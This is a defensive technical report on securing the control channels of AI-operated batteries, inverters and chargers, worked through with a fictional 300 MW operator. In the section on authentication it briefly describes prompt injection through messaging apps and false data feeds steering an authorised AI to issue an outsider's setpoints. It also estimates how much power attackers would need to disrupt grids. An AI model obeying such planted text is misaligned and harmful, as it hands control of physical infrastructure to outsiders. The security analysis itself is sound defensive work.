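# Securing the control channels of AI-operated energy assets

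## What AI-operated energy assets are and how commands reach them

An AI-operated energy asset is a piece of electrical equipment, such as a battery, a solar inverter or a car charger, that takes its operating instructions from software that forecasts, plans or learns. People set the goals and watch the results, but they do not write each instruction. The usual instruction is a setpoint, a target value such as "discharge at 20 MW". It travels along a control channel, the whole path from the AI to the equipment, including programming interfaces, networks and gateways. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office systems that handle email and invoices.

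Batteries are the main example of AI-operated energy assets, because a battery can switch from drawing power to supplying it almost at once, and a person or a program has to choose when. The California Energy Commission (2026) counted 21,112 MW of battery storage serving the state in August 2026, up from less than 700 MW in 2019. Nearly 16,000 MW of that is in 310 large installations inside California, and another 3,000 MW is in more than 300,000 small systems at homes, schools, farms and businesses.

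A hypothetical operator runs one grid battery of 100 MW and 200 MWh. Megawatts measure how fast energy flows and megawatt-hours measure how much the battery holds, so at full power this one empties in two hours. The operator is also an aggregator, a company that commands many small assets as one fleet, also called a "virtual power plant". Its fleet is 40,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, or 200 MW in total. One AI commands the grid battery and the fleet, a combined 300 MW, two thirds of which is in other people's homes.

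These sizes are ordinary. California's large installations average about 52 MW. On 6 October 2026, more than 85,000 owners of Tesla's Powerwall home battery sent over 600 MW to the Californian grid (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch*). That is about 7 kW per home, from twice as many homes as the invented operator has.

### Three kinds of AI operator

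At an energy asset, "AI" can mean an optimiser, a learned control policy or a language-model agent, and each fails differently.

An optimiser forecasts prices and demand, then solves a mathematical problem to find the best schedule. For the 100 MW battery the problem is short enough to write down. Let p(t) be the power it discharges in interval t (negative when charging), E(t) the energy in store and Δt the length of the interval. The optimiser maximises the sum of price(t) × p(t) × Δt, subject to:

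- −100 MW ≤ p(t) ≤ 100 MW
- 0 ≤ E(t) ≤ 200 MWh
- E(t+1) = E(t) − p(t) × Δt

Suppose power costs $20 per MWh at noon and $200 in the evening. Ignoring losses, the best schedule is to fill a 200 MWh battery at noon for $4,000 and sell the energy in the evening for $40,000. An optimiser given a false price forecast or a false reading of E(t) will find the best schedule for those false inputs and send it out, and the schedule will look normal.

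Optimisers are in full commercial use. In August 2026, AMPYR Australia, a developer of grid batteries, chose OptiGrid's AI forecasting and bidding software for its portfolio after comparing rival products on a simulated model of one of its planned batteries (Heynes, 2026, *OptiGrid wins AMPYR Australia battery storage optimisation deal after digital twin benchmarking*). The choice of software matters a good deal to the owner. When South Australian prices twice hit the market cap of AU$20,300 per MWh on the evening of 21 June 2026, some of the state's 15 grid batteries earned heavily while others were charging. OptiGrid's chief executive, whose company sells such software, attributed the difference mainly to bidding strategy and the management of stored energy.

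The volume of automated decisions is best documented in Australia, where generators and batteries may revise their market offers up to the last minutes. These revisions, called rebids, rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) attributes this growth to automated bidding. Not all of this bidding is AI in the everyday sense. The regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026) defines "auto-bidding" to include any algorithm that follows pre-defined rules with little or no human intervention. By that definition, auto-bidding produces the vast majority of rebids from renewable and battery plants. The distinction matters less for securing the control channel than it might seem, because a fixed rule and a neural network can send the same setpoint over the same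 connection.

A learned control policy maps sensor readings directly to actions instead of solving an explicit problem. Its developers train it, often by trial and error in a simulator. It responds quickly, but it produces no schedule for an engineer to inspect beforehand. It is hard to establish how far such policies already control commercial batteries, because vendors seldom publish the methods their products use. Simpler learned models do run close to the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, wrote joint guidance on AI in OT with partner agencies from several other countries. They list small pre-trained models on some modern controllers that detect anomalies, balance load or help maintain a known safe state. Letting such a model choose the setpoint would go beyond these uses.

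The third kind, the language-model agent, takes a request in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and calls software tools to carry them out. Its use in grid work is still mostly research. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes an agent built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can reach a simulator of local distribution grids only through 36 defined tools. Nine of those tools change simulated equipment, for example by adding a capacitor bank or moving a voltage regulator's tap.

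*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models working alone with models that had to pass the calculation to a trusted solver. In scheduling electric-car charging, the model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered, which is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to a solver. The paper proposes that the model plan and explain, the solver compute, and a separate verification step check every number against physical limits before an operator sees it. An agent built this way to repair grid faults still fixed only 17 of 39 test cases, though it cut total limit violations by about half.

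Commercial agents have nevertheless arrived, first in homes. In June 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sigenergy (2026) launched SigenAgent, which plans for a household's solar panels, battery and car charger from a stated goal such as lower bills. It has four parts: a household energy manager, a fault-finder, a power trader that times charging and discharging against market prices, and an assistant for business managers. Sigenergy's announcements do not name a language model, so SigenAgent is included here based on what it does. The company's figure of more than 200,000 plants is its installed base, which it can reach with a software update, but it is unclear how many customers have switched SigenAgent on.

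The two launch texts also differ on when the user must approve an action. In one, the household manager acts "only after the user confirms". In the other, Sigenergy requires explicit approval for "critical parameter changes". This leaves open which changes are critical and what the agent may change without asking, so a buyer should get a written list of both.

The largest home battery fleets may not need AI to discharge. On 9 September 2026, Tesla and the home-solar company Sunrun discharged about 140,000 home batteries over a three-hour evening period and supplied more than 580 MW at the peak. *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) gives two triggers, a day-ahead price above $200 per MWh in one programme and a call from the utility PG&E in the other. The October event beat that record within a month, with 745 MW from both companies. These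 fleets show how much power one remote command path can already move, whatever makes the decision to send the command. In June, the two companies and Renew Home (2026), which manages household devices, agreed to offer data centres and utilities more than 16 GW from home batteries, thermostats and vehicles. No one has yet dispatched all of that capacity together.

### One command, layer by layer

Suppose the fictional operator's AI decides at 18:00 that the grid battery should discharge at 20 MW. The command passes through seven layers, and each can block it for different reasons. The table shows the usual arrangement, but what each layer blocks depends on the product and how the owner configures it.

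| Layer | What happens to "discharge at 20 MW" | What the layer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Picks 20 MW from forecast prices and the battery's state of charge | Plans that break its own constraints, which an intruder in the AI could also change |
| Programming interface (API) | Receives the request in a fixed format | Callers without a valid credential, malformed requests, functions it does not offer |
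| Energy management system | Sets the request against contracts, market commitments and stored energy, then issues the site's setpoint | A setpoint that the battery lacks the charge to deliver, or that clashes with a commitment |
| Network | Carries the setpoint to the site through firewalls and a gateway | Connections from unknown addresses or over unapproved protocols |
| Site controller | Splits 20 MW among, say, 40 inverters at 0.5 MW each | Values outside its configured range, and remote commands while a technician has local control |
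| Inverter and battery management system | The inverter turns direct current into alternating current; the management system watches the cells | Power above the inverter's rating; discharge from cells that are too empty or too hot |
| Protective relay | Reads no commands; measures current, voltage and frequency | Nothing in advance; it trips the circuit breaker when a measurement leaves the permitted range |

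If the command were instead "charge at 100 MW", still at 18:00, when the grid is short of power, the site controller, the inverters and the relay would probably all let it through, because the battery was built for 100 MW. These lower layers protect the equipment from damage, but they have no information about whether the surrounding grid needs 100 MW of supply or can bear 100 MW of extra demand. The energy management system and the AI do have that information, and they also have the most connections to the outside.

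The route to the homes is shorter. Spread over 40,000 batteries, 20 MW is 500 W each. The aggregator's servers send the instruction over each household's own broadband to a small gateway in or near the battery that serves as the site controller. The operator manages no firewall there and has no engineer nearby. A home battery that receives "discharge at 5 kW" also cannot detect whether 39,999 others have just received the same message, so any limit on the fleet's total power has to be applied before the command is split among the homes.

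OT engineers often describe such layers with the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant. They also recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI doesn't need standing access to it. This is sound advice for an AI that predicts maintenance, but an AI that commands a battery can't follow it fully because its setpoints have to enter the OT network, even if the site fetches them over a connection it opens itself.

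### How OT differs from office computing

The owner of a grid battery expects to run it for about fifteen years, often beside relays and switchgear that are even older, and cannot take it out of service for every software patch. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that many OT environments rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats or much computing power. Some of this equipment cannot check a digital signature, so a newer device in front of it has to protect the messages.

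Most battery sites also have no staff present. If a controller stops responding, a technician may be hours away, and visiting 40,000 homes in a week is impractical. The equipment therefore needs a fallback state, which is a safe mode it enters by itself when valid commands stop arriving. Sigenergy, for instance, says its systems have pre-programmed backup strategies for network outages.

Timing is tighter, especially towards the bottom of the table. A protective relay has to act within a fraction of a second, while an optimiser that follows the Australian market works in five-minute steps. The agencies warn that AI may miss OT's strict deadlines and that a cloud connection can add delay. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and they want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

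They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. Commercial practice differs from this guidance. Australia's market receives 73 million rebids a year, or about 139 a minute. A rebid is an offer, not a setpoint, but it helps determine what the market operator tells a battery to do, and nobody approves offers one by one at that rate. People can realistically approve only the range within which the software acts, along with the exceptions.

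The effects of a harmful command to an energy asset can also be harder to undo than the deletion of a file, which a company can restore from a backup. If someone drains the 200 MWh battery at 16:00, the operator needs two hours at full power to refill it, and the energy is missing for the start of the evening peak. A damaged transformer or an overheated cell takes far longer to repair or replace, and an injury may be permanent.

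### Authentication, authorisation and takeover

Authentication means proving which person, device or program is sending a message. The proof is a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated sender may give a particular command. System designers often treat the two as one, but they should keep them separate.

The invented operator has a forecasting program that reads meter data from the grid battery every few minutes, and it holds a valid certificate for that purpose. One evening it sends the site controller "discharge at 20 MW". The controller checks the certificate and finds it genuine, so the sender passes authentication. The controller then looks up what the forecasting program may do, finds "read measurements" and nothing else, and rejects the command. A controller that made only the first check would have started discharging.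 (How a device makes that check, and how it detects a message that someone altered on the way, is a question of protocol security.)

The forecasting program had so few permissions because the operator applied least privilege, which means giving each person, device and program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The AI that sets the schedule must also be able to send setpoints, but it does not need to change relay settings or install firmware.

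An asset has been taken over when someone without authority decides what it does. The obvious method is to steal access. An intruder with the scheduling AI's credential passes both checks because the controller cannot distinguish the intruder from the credential's owner. An outsider can also mislead the authorised AI without stealing its credential. The command then comes from a genuine sender with valid permission, but the outsider has chosen the setpoint. A false price feed can be enough to mislead an optimiser. A language-model agent may be misled by prompt injection, which is text planted in something the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. SigenAgent already connects to WhatsApp and Telegram, which could carry such text.

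## Estimating the harm a takeover could do

A stolen credential or a false price feed may give an outsider control of the example operator's 300 MW, but the equipment and the grid limit what the outsider can do with it. The possible harms range from the loss of an evening's income to danger to people. The operator should estimate each harm before choosing firewalls or permissions, to learn which parts of the control channel need the most protection.

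### Kinds of effect

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against industrial control systems. The catalogue lists twelve kinds of impact, but some overlap and some describe motives, such as lost revenue. For an energy asset, five effects cover most of the possible harm.

| Effect | Meaning | At the example operator |
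|---|---|---|
| Loss of view | Staff cannot see the state of the equipment | The stored energy vanishes from the screen while the battery keeps discharging |
| Loss of control | Staff cannot command the equipment | Someone orders the battery to stop, and it continues |
| Manipulated commands | Someone without authority changes setpoints or other parameters | The battery and the homes start charging at 18:00 |
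| Manipulated readings | Staff or controllers receive false reports | The AI reads 180 MWh in a battery that holds 20 MWh, and sells energy it does not have |
| Damaged equipment | Devices break down, sometimes because someone first switched off their protection | Inverters no longer start after a bad firmware update |

The first two effects can be temporary or lasting. MITRE calls them a "denial" of view or control if they end when the interference stops, and a "loss" if they persist. After a loss of view, someone has to restart the equipment on site or run it by hand. One technician can drive to the grid battery, but visiting 40,000 homes could take months. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) gives the 2025 attacks in Poland as an example, in which the attackers wiped devices and damaged protection relays.

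An attacker can also combine effects, for example by running the battery hard for weeks while falsifying its readings so that the screens show a normal schedule. MITRE lists the theft of operational information separately. A battery's schedule is valuable to a thief because a trader who knows when a 100 MW battery will start charging can buy power first.

### What built-in protection stops

Most energy equipment has some protection that works without the control channel. It stops commands that would push the device outside its safe range, but lets through those that harm only the owner's income or the surrounding grid.

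**Batteries.** The battery management system disconnects cells that become too hot, too full or too empty, which defeats most attempts to damage a battery with setpoints alone. It does not usually limit how often the battery cycles. A full charge and discharge takes four hours, so six cycles fit into a day. If the owner planned for one cycle a day over fifteen years, or about 5,500 cycles, a week of non-stop cycling uses up less than 1% of the battery's life, so the wear becomes serious only if nobody notices the cycling for months.

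The operator loses revenue faster. An intruder who empties the battery in the afternoon prevents the $40,000 evening sale from the earlier example. At the South Australian price cap, a 100 MW battery would earn about AU$2 million for each hour of full discharge. An operator that had already promised the energy might have to buy it from others at the same price.

**Inverters.** The consultancy DNV (2025) describes the European rules in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a report for the trade association SolarPower Europe. An inverter must disconnect when the grid voltage stays outside 85% to 110% of its nominal value, when the frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz, or when the grid around it loses power. These rules do not prevent a valid command from stopping generation or changing reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load and which grid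 operators use to control voltage.

DNV notes that people can change the parameters behind these rules remotely as well as on site. A limit that can be changed through the control channel gives no protection against someone who has taken over that channel. An owner who relies on built-in protection should therefore find out which settings a remote user can change.

Some intruders have no interest in the power itself. The University of Pittsburgh's *Inverter-Based Security Threats to Solar Energy Resources* describes a case that a Japanese manufacturer confirmed in May 2024. Attackers seeking money had hijacked 800 of the company's monitoring devices at solar sites whose owners had not installed a security update. They did not disrupt the grid.

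**Chargers.** A car's battery management system decides how much current to accept, up to the maximum the charger offers, so a hijacked charger should not be able to overcharge the battery. But it can withhold charge, leaving drivers with empty batteries in the morning, or draw power at the wrong time. Suppose a car park has 40 chargers of 11 kW on a supply rated for 200 kW, and software divides the available power among them. If an intruder removes the shared limit, the chargers can draw 440 kW and trip the main breaker, cutting power to the whole site.

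**Heat plants.** Heat pumps, electric boilers and district heating plants usually have safeguards that work without a network, such as pressure relief valves and switches that cut the power at a set temperature. These prevent a boiler from bursting, but they don't stop an intruder from turning off the heat in winter. A well-insulated building takes hours to cool, which gives the operator time to react. If the heat stays off, old and ill residents suffer first.

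No device can detect misuse of the electricity market, because every command involved is ordinary. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who raises demand by 5% during peak hours, which increased the cost of generation by 20% and benefited the owners of the reserve plants. Someone who controls 300 MW could likewise try to move a price on which an accomplice has bet, and the operator might notice only that its schedule had started to lose money.

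### How fast the frequency would fall

An alternating-current grid stays at its nominal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, only while generation matches consumption. If consumption suddenly exceeds generation, the spinning turbines and generators supply the difference from their kinetic energy. This slows them down and lowers the frequency.

The rate of the fall follows from school physics. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a small frequency change df alters the stored energy E by 2E × df / f0, where f0 is the nominal frequency. A power imbalance ΔP alters E by ΔP every second. Equating the two gives:

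df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2E)

Engineers usually state E in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), which for this purpose are the same as gigajoules.

For the example operator the worst moment comes when all 300 MW is discharging into the evening peak and a command arrives to charge at full power. The grid loses 300 MW of supply and gains 300 MW of demand, so ΔP is 600 MW. On a 50 Hz grid:

- With E = 120 GVA·s, the frequency falls at 600 × 50 / (2 × 120,000) = 0.125 Hz per second.
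- With E = 23 GVA·s, it falls at 600 × 50 / (2 × 23,000) = 0.65 Hz per second.

The first value of E is the minimum that Great Britain's system operator adopted in 2024, and the second is the minimum that the operators on the island of Ireland have used. Both are small amounts of energy. 120 GVA·s is about 33 MWh, a sixth of what the operator's grid battery holds when full.

Automatic reserves can stop the fall in frequency, but they need time. In continental Europe, primary control has to start within 2 seconds and may take up to 30 seconds to deploy fully, according to an early analysis of the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 by the German university FAU (2025). The frequency fell too steeply that day for primary control to succeed, according to the same analysis. If nothing responds for 2 seconds, the example operator's reversal lowers the frequency by 0.25 Hz in the larger system and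 by 1.3 Hz in the smaller one. A fall of 1.3 Hz would take a 50 Hz grid below 49 Hz, the level at which continental European grids start to disconnect customers. Small grids therefore pay for faster reserves, often from batteries. If the operator's own battery is one of these, a takeover also removes part of the reserve when the grid needs it.

The 600 MW is an upper bound. The grid battery can reverse almost at once, but the commands to the homes travel over 40,000 broadband connections. Some gateways will be offline, and some home batteries will be too full to charge. If only the grid battery reverses, ΔP is 200 MW and the frequency falls at 0.04 or 0.22 Hz per second.

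Whether a grid survives depends on how large a sudden loss its operator keeps reserves for, usually the loss of the largest power station or cable that could fail at once. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) gives the Texas figure below, which corresponds to nuclear units going offline at the same time.

| Grid | Sudden loss it plans to survive | 600 MW as a share of that |
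|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW | 20% |
| Texas | 2,700 MW | 22% |
| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | 33% |
| Island of Ireland | About 500 MW | 120% |

Grid operators revise these figures, so an asset owner should ask for the current ones. On the three larger grids, the example operator could exhaust the reserves only if something else failed at the same time. In Ireland it could exhaust them by itself, so an operator of this size there would have to treat a full reversal as a threat to the island's supply.

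### What the frequency formula leaves out

The formula treats the grid as one spinning mass and leaves out the wires. A takeover too small to disturb the frequency can still push the voltage in one neighbourhood out of its permitted range, overload a line or set off an oscillation.

Suppose 30 of the home batteries share a 400 V street cable with a resistance of 0.05 ohms between the transformer and the houses. When they send power P into the cable, the voltage at the houses rises by a fraction of roughly P × R / V². At 5 kW each they supply 150 kW, and the rise is 150,000 × 0.05 / 400², or 4.7%. If rooftop panels have already raised the voltage to 106% of nominal on a sunny afternoon, the batteries raise it above 110%, and inverters on the street must disconnect if it stays that high. DNV points out that this includes inverters that no intruder has compromised. The grid then loses their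 output too.

False readings can do the same harm without any forged commands. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar systems, some of which asked to export more power. A safety gate, a separate program that predicts the physical effect of an action before allowing it, approved or rejected each request. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. When an attacker falsified the solar systems' readings, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, because it based its predictions on those readings. A version that also used independent electricity meters approved 3.1%. It also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of which lay within 1% of the limit. An operator of home batteries would lose some exports to that caution, but the independent meters are clearly worth using.

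Line overloads can appear far from the equipment that causes them, since the physics of the network determines which lines carry the extra power. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and a relay disconnects it after a delay that shrinks as the current grows. Huang and colleagues model the delay T in seconds as:

T = 0.14 × Tp / ((I / Ith)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the current, Ith is the relay's threshold, and Tp is a setting, which they put at 0.05. A current 10% above the threshold trips the line after about 3.7 seconds, and a current twice the threshold trips it after half a second. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

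The harm from repeated switching is harder to estimate with a simple formula. Large grids have natural frequencies at which power swings between regions, and a load that changes in step with these swings can amplify them. Alanazi, Kim and Cotilla-Sanchez, in *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids*, found that an attacker with relatively few resources could destabilise a simulated transmission grid this way. The example operator should therefore assess how often its batteries may switch between charging and discharging, as well as how much power they move.

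### The dispute over large attacks

The operator's home batteries add up to 200 MW, close to the size of an attack that Soltan and colleagues simulated on the Polish grid. They assumed that an attacker had hijacked household devices, such as 1 kW air conditioners and 5 kW water heaters, and switched them on together. In the simulation, which used data from the grid's summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand, or 210 MW, caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the load.

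In a separate simulation of grid frequency, Soltan and colleagues found that a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a model of the western American grid. The model is drastically simplified, with nine nodes and 315 MW of demand. They used it because they knew of no large, realistic model for this purpose that academics could obtain.

Huang and colleagues replied that these simulations left out the grid's own defences. The most important is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency drops too far, sparing essential users such as hospitals. In the same nine-node model, they found that a 15% rise in demand caused a blackout without load shedding, but when relays disconnected 15% of the demand in two steps, every generator kept running.

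They then simulated a real North American regional grid of more than 5,000 nodes, which they had agreed not to name:

- **1% more demand (823 MW).** The frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 Hz in about nine seconds and settled. No protection had to act.
- **10% more demand (8,227 MW).** Load shedding disconnected 5% of the demand after a few seconds. No further lines became overloaded.
- **A rise in demand, then a larger drop, with the attacker holding up to 20% of demand.** The frequency overshot to 61.7 Hz. Generators disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz, so the margin was a tenth of a hertz.
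- **30% more demand.** Parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies, and the worst-affected part needed all three stages of load shedding, which total 25%. The frequency then stopped falling.
- **30% less demand.** A quarter of the generation disconnected, after which the frequency returned to nearly 60 Hz.

They also found the Polish result implausible. Operators must run a transmission grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule called N-1. Texas holds 2,700 MW of reserves for this, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. In the much larger eastern and western American grids, 1% of demand is slightly more than the output of two nuclear units. That the Polish model collapsed after a 1% rise in demand, they argued, suggests that it did not meet the rule before the rise. Soltan and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. In their view, N-1 prepares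 a grid for the loss of one generator, while a rise in demand everywhere sends power over different lines and can overload them even if there is enough generation.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about when an overloaded line disconnects. Soltan and colleagues removed a line once its flow exceeded its rated capacity. That is too soon, since operators tolerate overloads for a while in an emergency. Huang and colleagues started the relay's timer only when the flow reached twice the line's limit, which is optimistic about how well the grid would hold up.

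For an operator on a large grid, the reply is the more convincing of the two. The 600 MW reversal is smaller than the smallest attack Huang and colleagues tested, which disconnected nothing. But they assumed that every relay works as configured, that the grid meets N-1, and that the attacker's devices are evenly spread.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) dropped the assumption that an attack is spread evenly across the grid. On a 39-node model of the New England grid, evenly spread attacks succeeded in at most a few per cent of cases. Attacks from a few neighbouring places succeeded far more often, because distant generators could not deliver enough power to the affected area. Load shedding helped little, since it disconnected customers evenly across the grid. But only five or six of the 9,139 possible combinations of three nodes gave the attacker a reasonable chance.

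An aggregator's home batteries usually cluster where subsidies are generous and installers are active. The example operator should therefore count its megawatts per substation as well as in total, and ask the grid company which substations have the least margin.

Load shedding, the protection on which Huang and colleagues' conclusion rests, has another limit. It can make voltage problems worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout. The blackout was an accident, which Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, describes as a cascade. Power began to oscillate 0.6 times a second, apparently because of an anomaly at a solar plant in Badajoz. The Spanish grid operator stopped the oscillations, but its measures raised the voltage and left the system less able to absorb further disturbances. Generators then disconnected one after another because of the voltage, and the frequency fell only afterwards.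 Load shedding started as designed and raised the voltage further.

Reversemode (2026), a security research site, analysed which parts of the blackout someone could realistically reproduce through compromised inverters. The research found vulnerabilities in products from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, and estimates that they affect tens of thousands of inverters, which together connect tens of gigawatts of generation. This does not make a second such blackout likely, but an analysis that considered only how often such blackouts happen would miss the danger.

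A takeover could do more harm while a grid is recovering from a blackout. Grid operators restart the grid as small islands and then join them together, and each island has little spinning mass. Soltan and colleagues found in their small model that a 10 to 20% rise in demand at this stage could black out the islands again. In an island of 1,000 MW, the example operator's 300 MW would be more than enough to do this.

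### How much inverter power an attacker would need

In its 2025 project *SUN:DOWN*, the security company Forescout catalogued 93 known vulnerabilities in solar equipment, 80% of which were rated high or critical in severity. Monitoring devices accounted for 38% of the vulnerabilities, cloud services for 25% and inverters for 15%. Forescout then examined products from six of the ten largest manufacturers and found 46 new vulnerabilities in those made by Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. An attacker could have used some of these to control entire fleets of inverters. The manufacturers have since fixed all 46.

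Forescout based its estimate of the possible harm on earlier simulations, which had found that an attacker would need to control 4.5 GW to bring the European grid frequency down to 49 Hz, where load shedding begins. Europe has about 270 GW of solar capacity, so the attacker would need less than 2% of it.

Both steps assume favourable conditions for the attacker. The 4.5 GW figure applies when demand is low and wind and solar supply much of it, so few heavy machines are spinning. With more spinning mass in the same simulations, the single jump had to be 6 GW at the year's lowest demand and 10.5 GW at its highest. The 270 GW figure is what the panels could produce in full sun. If they are running at half power, the attacker has to switch off 9 GW of capacity, more than 3% of the total, to remove 4.5 GW of output, and at night there is no output to remove.

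Other estimates range more widely. According to Euronews (2025), DNV's report warns that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have serious implications for Europe's grid. Experts cited in DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) put the figure at 6 to 10 GW. The estimates differ partly because they reflect different thresholds. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, so grid operators have no guaranteed margin beyond that. The higher figures are closer to the loss that would force operators to disconnect customers on an ordinary day.

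A solar inverter can only withdraw the power it is producing, but a battery can go from full discharge to full charge, a change of twice its rated power. A change of 4.5 GW therefore takes 2.25 GW of batteries, about a tenth of the capacity now serving California. The example operator's 600 MW swing would supply 13% of that change.

A takeover of a shared supplier might bring down the European grid, although a takeover of a single operator of this size could not. Euronews also reports DNV's finding that over a dozen manufacturers control significantly more than 3 GW of installed capacity. The example operator should therefore estimate a second case, in which someone takes over its battery manufacturer's cloud service and commands its fleet and other companies' fleets at once. The reserves that could have absorbed its 600 MW would then already be in use.

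### Ranking the worst outcomes

Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Engineers first identify the events that an organisation could not tolerate and score them by severity, using criteria such as the area affected, the duration, the danger to people and the cost. They then trace which systems and routes could lead to each event. They give likelihood little weight at the start, because past frequencies are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do.

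This approach gives roughly the following order for the example operator on a small or medium-sized grid. The repair figure assumes 50 technicians who each visit eight homes a day.

| Rank | Outcome | Severity | What the design has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A battery catches fire after someone disables its protection | Possible deaths; permanent damage | Access to relay and battery management settings |
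| 2 | All 300 MW reverses at once, or does so repeatedly | Up to 600 MW within seconds; more than Ireland's planned loss and a third of Great Britain's | Combined power of both assets, and how fast and how often it changes |
| 3 | Bad firmware disables 40,000 home batteries | About 100 working days of repairs; households lose their backup power | How many homes can receive an update at once |
| 4 | Voltage or current exceeds limits in one district | Local outages and damaged appliances | Power per street and substation |
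| 5 | The batteries are empty before the evening peak | Up to 300 MW missing; at least two hours to refill the grid battery | Minimum stored energy at set times |
| 6 | Someone trades on or against the schedule | About AU$2 million an hour at the Australian price cap | Who can read and change the schedule |
| 7 | Excess cycling wears out the grid battery | Under 1% of its life per week | Cycles per day |

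The order depends on the location. On the continental European grid, the second and third outcomes swap, because the reserves can absorb 600 MW while the households would still wait months for a repair. The fifth outcome would rank higher for a fleet that supplies backup power to people with medical equipment at home.

The operator can reduce several of these harms by limiting the commands to charge and discharge. These limits would not prevent the fire or the disabled homes, because an intruder would cause those through protection settings and firmware. The operator therefore has to include the maintenance connections when searching for routes into the system, even if the AI never uses them.

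## Finding every route to the controls

Maintenance connections are one of several routes that bypass the AI. The grid company can order a cut in output, and the manufacturer can replace the software in every inverter overnight. The operator therefore needs a complete list of routes before it decides which to protect and how.

### How to list the routes

The list should start at the equipment, because a network diagram shows only the connections that somebody remembered to draw. The work has five steps:

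1. List every device that can change what the asset does, including relays and battery management systems.
2. Find every way into each device: cables, radios, SIM cards, memory ports and user accounts.
3. Follow each one outwards until it ends at a person or an organisation.
4. Record its owner, credential, reach and off switch.
5. Look for places where one route ends on a device from which another begins.

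The second step takes the most time. Manuals and contracts are a start, but someone also has to walk round the site looking for aerials and check the phone bills for forgotten SIM cards. A recording of the network traffic then shows which devices exchange messages. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, recommends listening to this traffic passively. Sending test messages to every device instead can knock older equipment offline. CISA also warns that automated tools may find only part of a heavily divided network.

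The owner of a route is whoever decides who may use it, which is not always the company that pays for it. The credential entry should give the number of people, devices or sites that share the credential. Reach means everything a user of the route could change, measured in megawatts where possible. The off switch entry covers what closes the route, who may close it, how long that takes and what else stops working when it closes.

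Drawing each device as a point and each permitted connection as an arrow helps with the fifth step. A route's true reach is every device you can get to by following the arrows from its entrance. Suppose a cellular router at the grid battery is meant only to send meter readings, but a cable also connects it to the site controller's network. Anyone who gets into the router can then reach the controls for 100 MW.

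The table gives a plausible result for the example operator.

| Route | Owner | Credential | Reach | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own channel | Operator | The AI's certificate | Setpoints for both assets, 300 MW | Revoke the certificate; equipment enters its fallback state |
| Control-room screens | Operator | Staff password and second factor | Setpoints and operating limits, 300 MW | Disable the account; use the panel on site |
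| Price and forecast feeds | Data suppliers | Access key | No commands, but false data can mislead the AI about all 300 MW | Change to another supplier or a fixed schedule |
| Remote maintenance | Battery contractor | Contractor's account | Software, relay and cell protection settings of the grid battery, 100 MW | Close the connection at the site firewall |
| Backup cellular router | Operator | SIM card and administrator password | Everything on the network it is wired to | Suspend the SIM card; the site loses its backup link |
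| Grid company's link | Grid company | SIM card on a private network | Orders to cut output, 100 MW, and any device wired to the same terminal | Only by agreement with the grid company |
| Home battery cloud | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's staff accounts and device keys | Setpoints and settings of 40,000 homes, 200 MW, plus other companies' fleets | None at the operator; households can disconnect their broadband |
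| Firmware updates | Manufacturers | Key that signs the updates | Everything a device does, including its protection, 300 MW | Grid battery: refuse automatic updates. Homes: only by contract |
| Installers' accounts | Local installers | Installer's password | Settings of the homes each one fitted, for example 3,000 homes or 15 MW | Ask the manufacturer to close the account |
| Ports on site | Operator | Door key and laptop | Any device in the battery container | Locks; disable unused ports |

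The operator can close most of the routes to the grid battery by itself, but it depends on the manufacturer and the installers to close the routes to the homes.

The company should test each off switch during planned maintenance, with the plant's operators present. They may discover that the backup router also carries the fire alarm signal, or that a contractor's account still works a year after the contract ended.

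### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants that day. They did not ask for money. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks, compared the attacks to arson.

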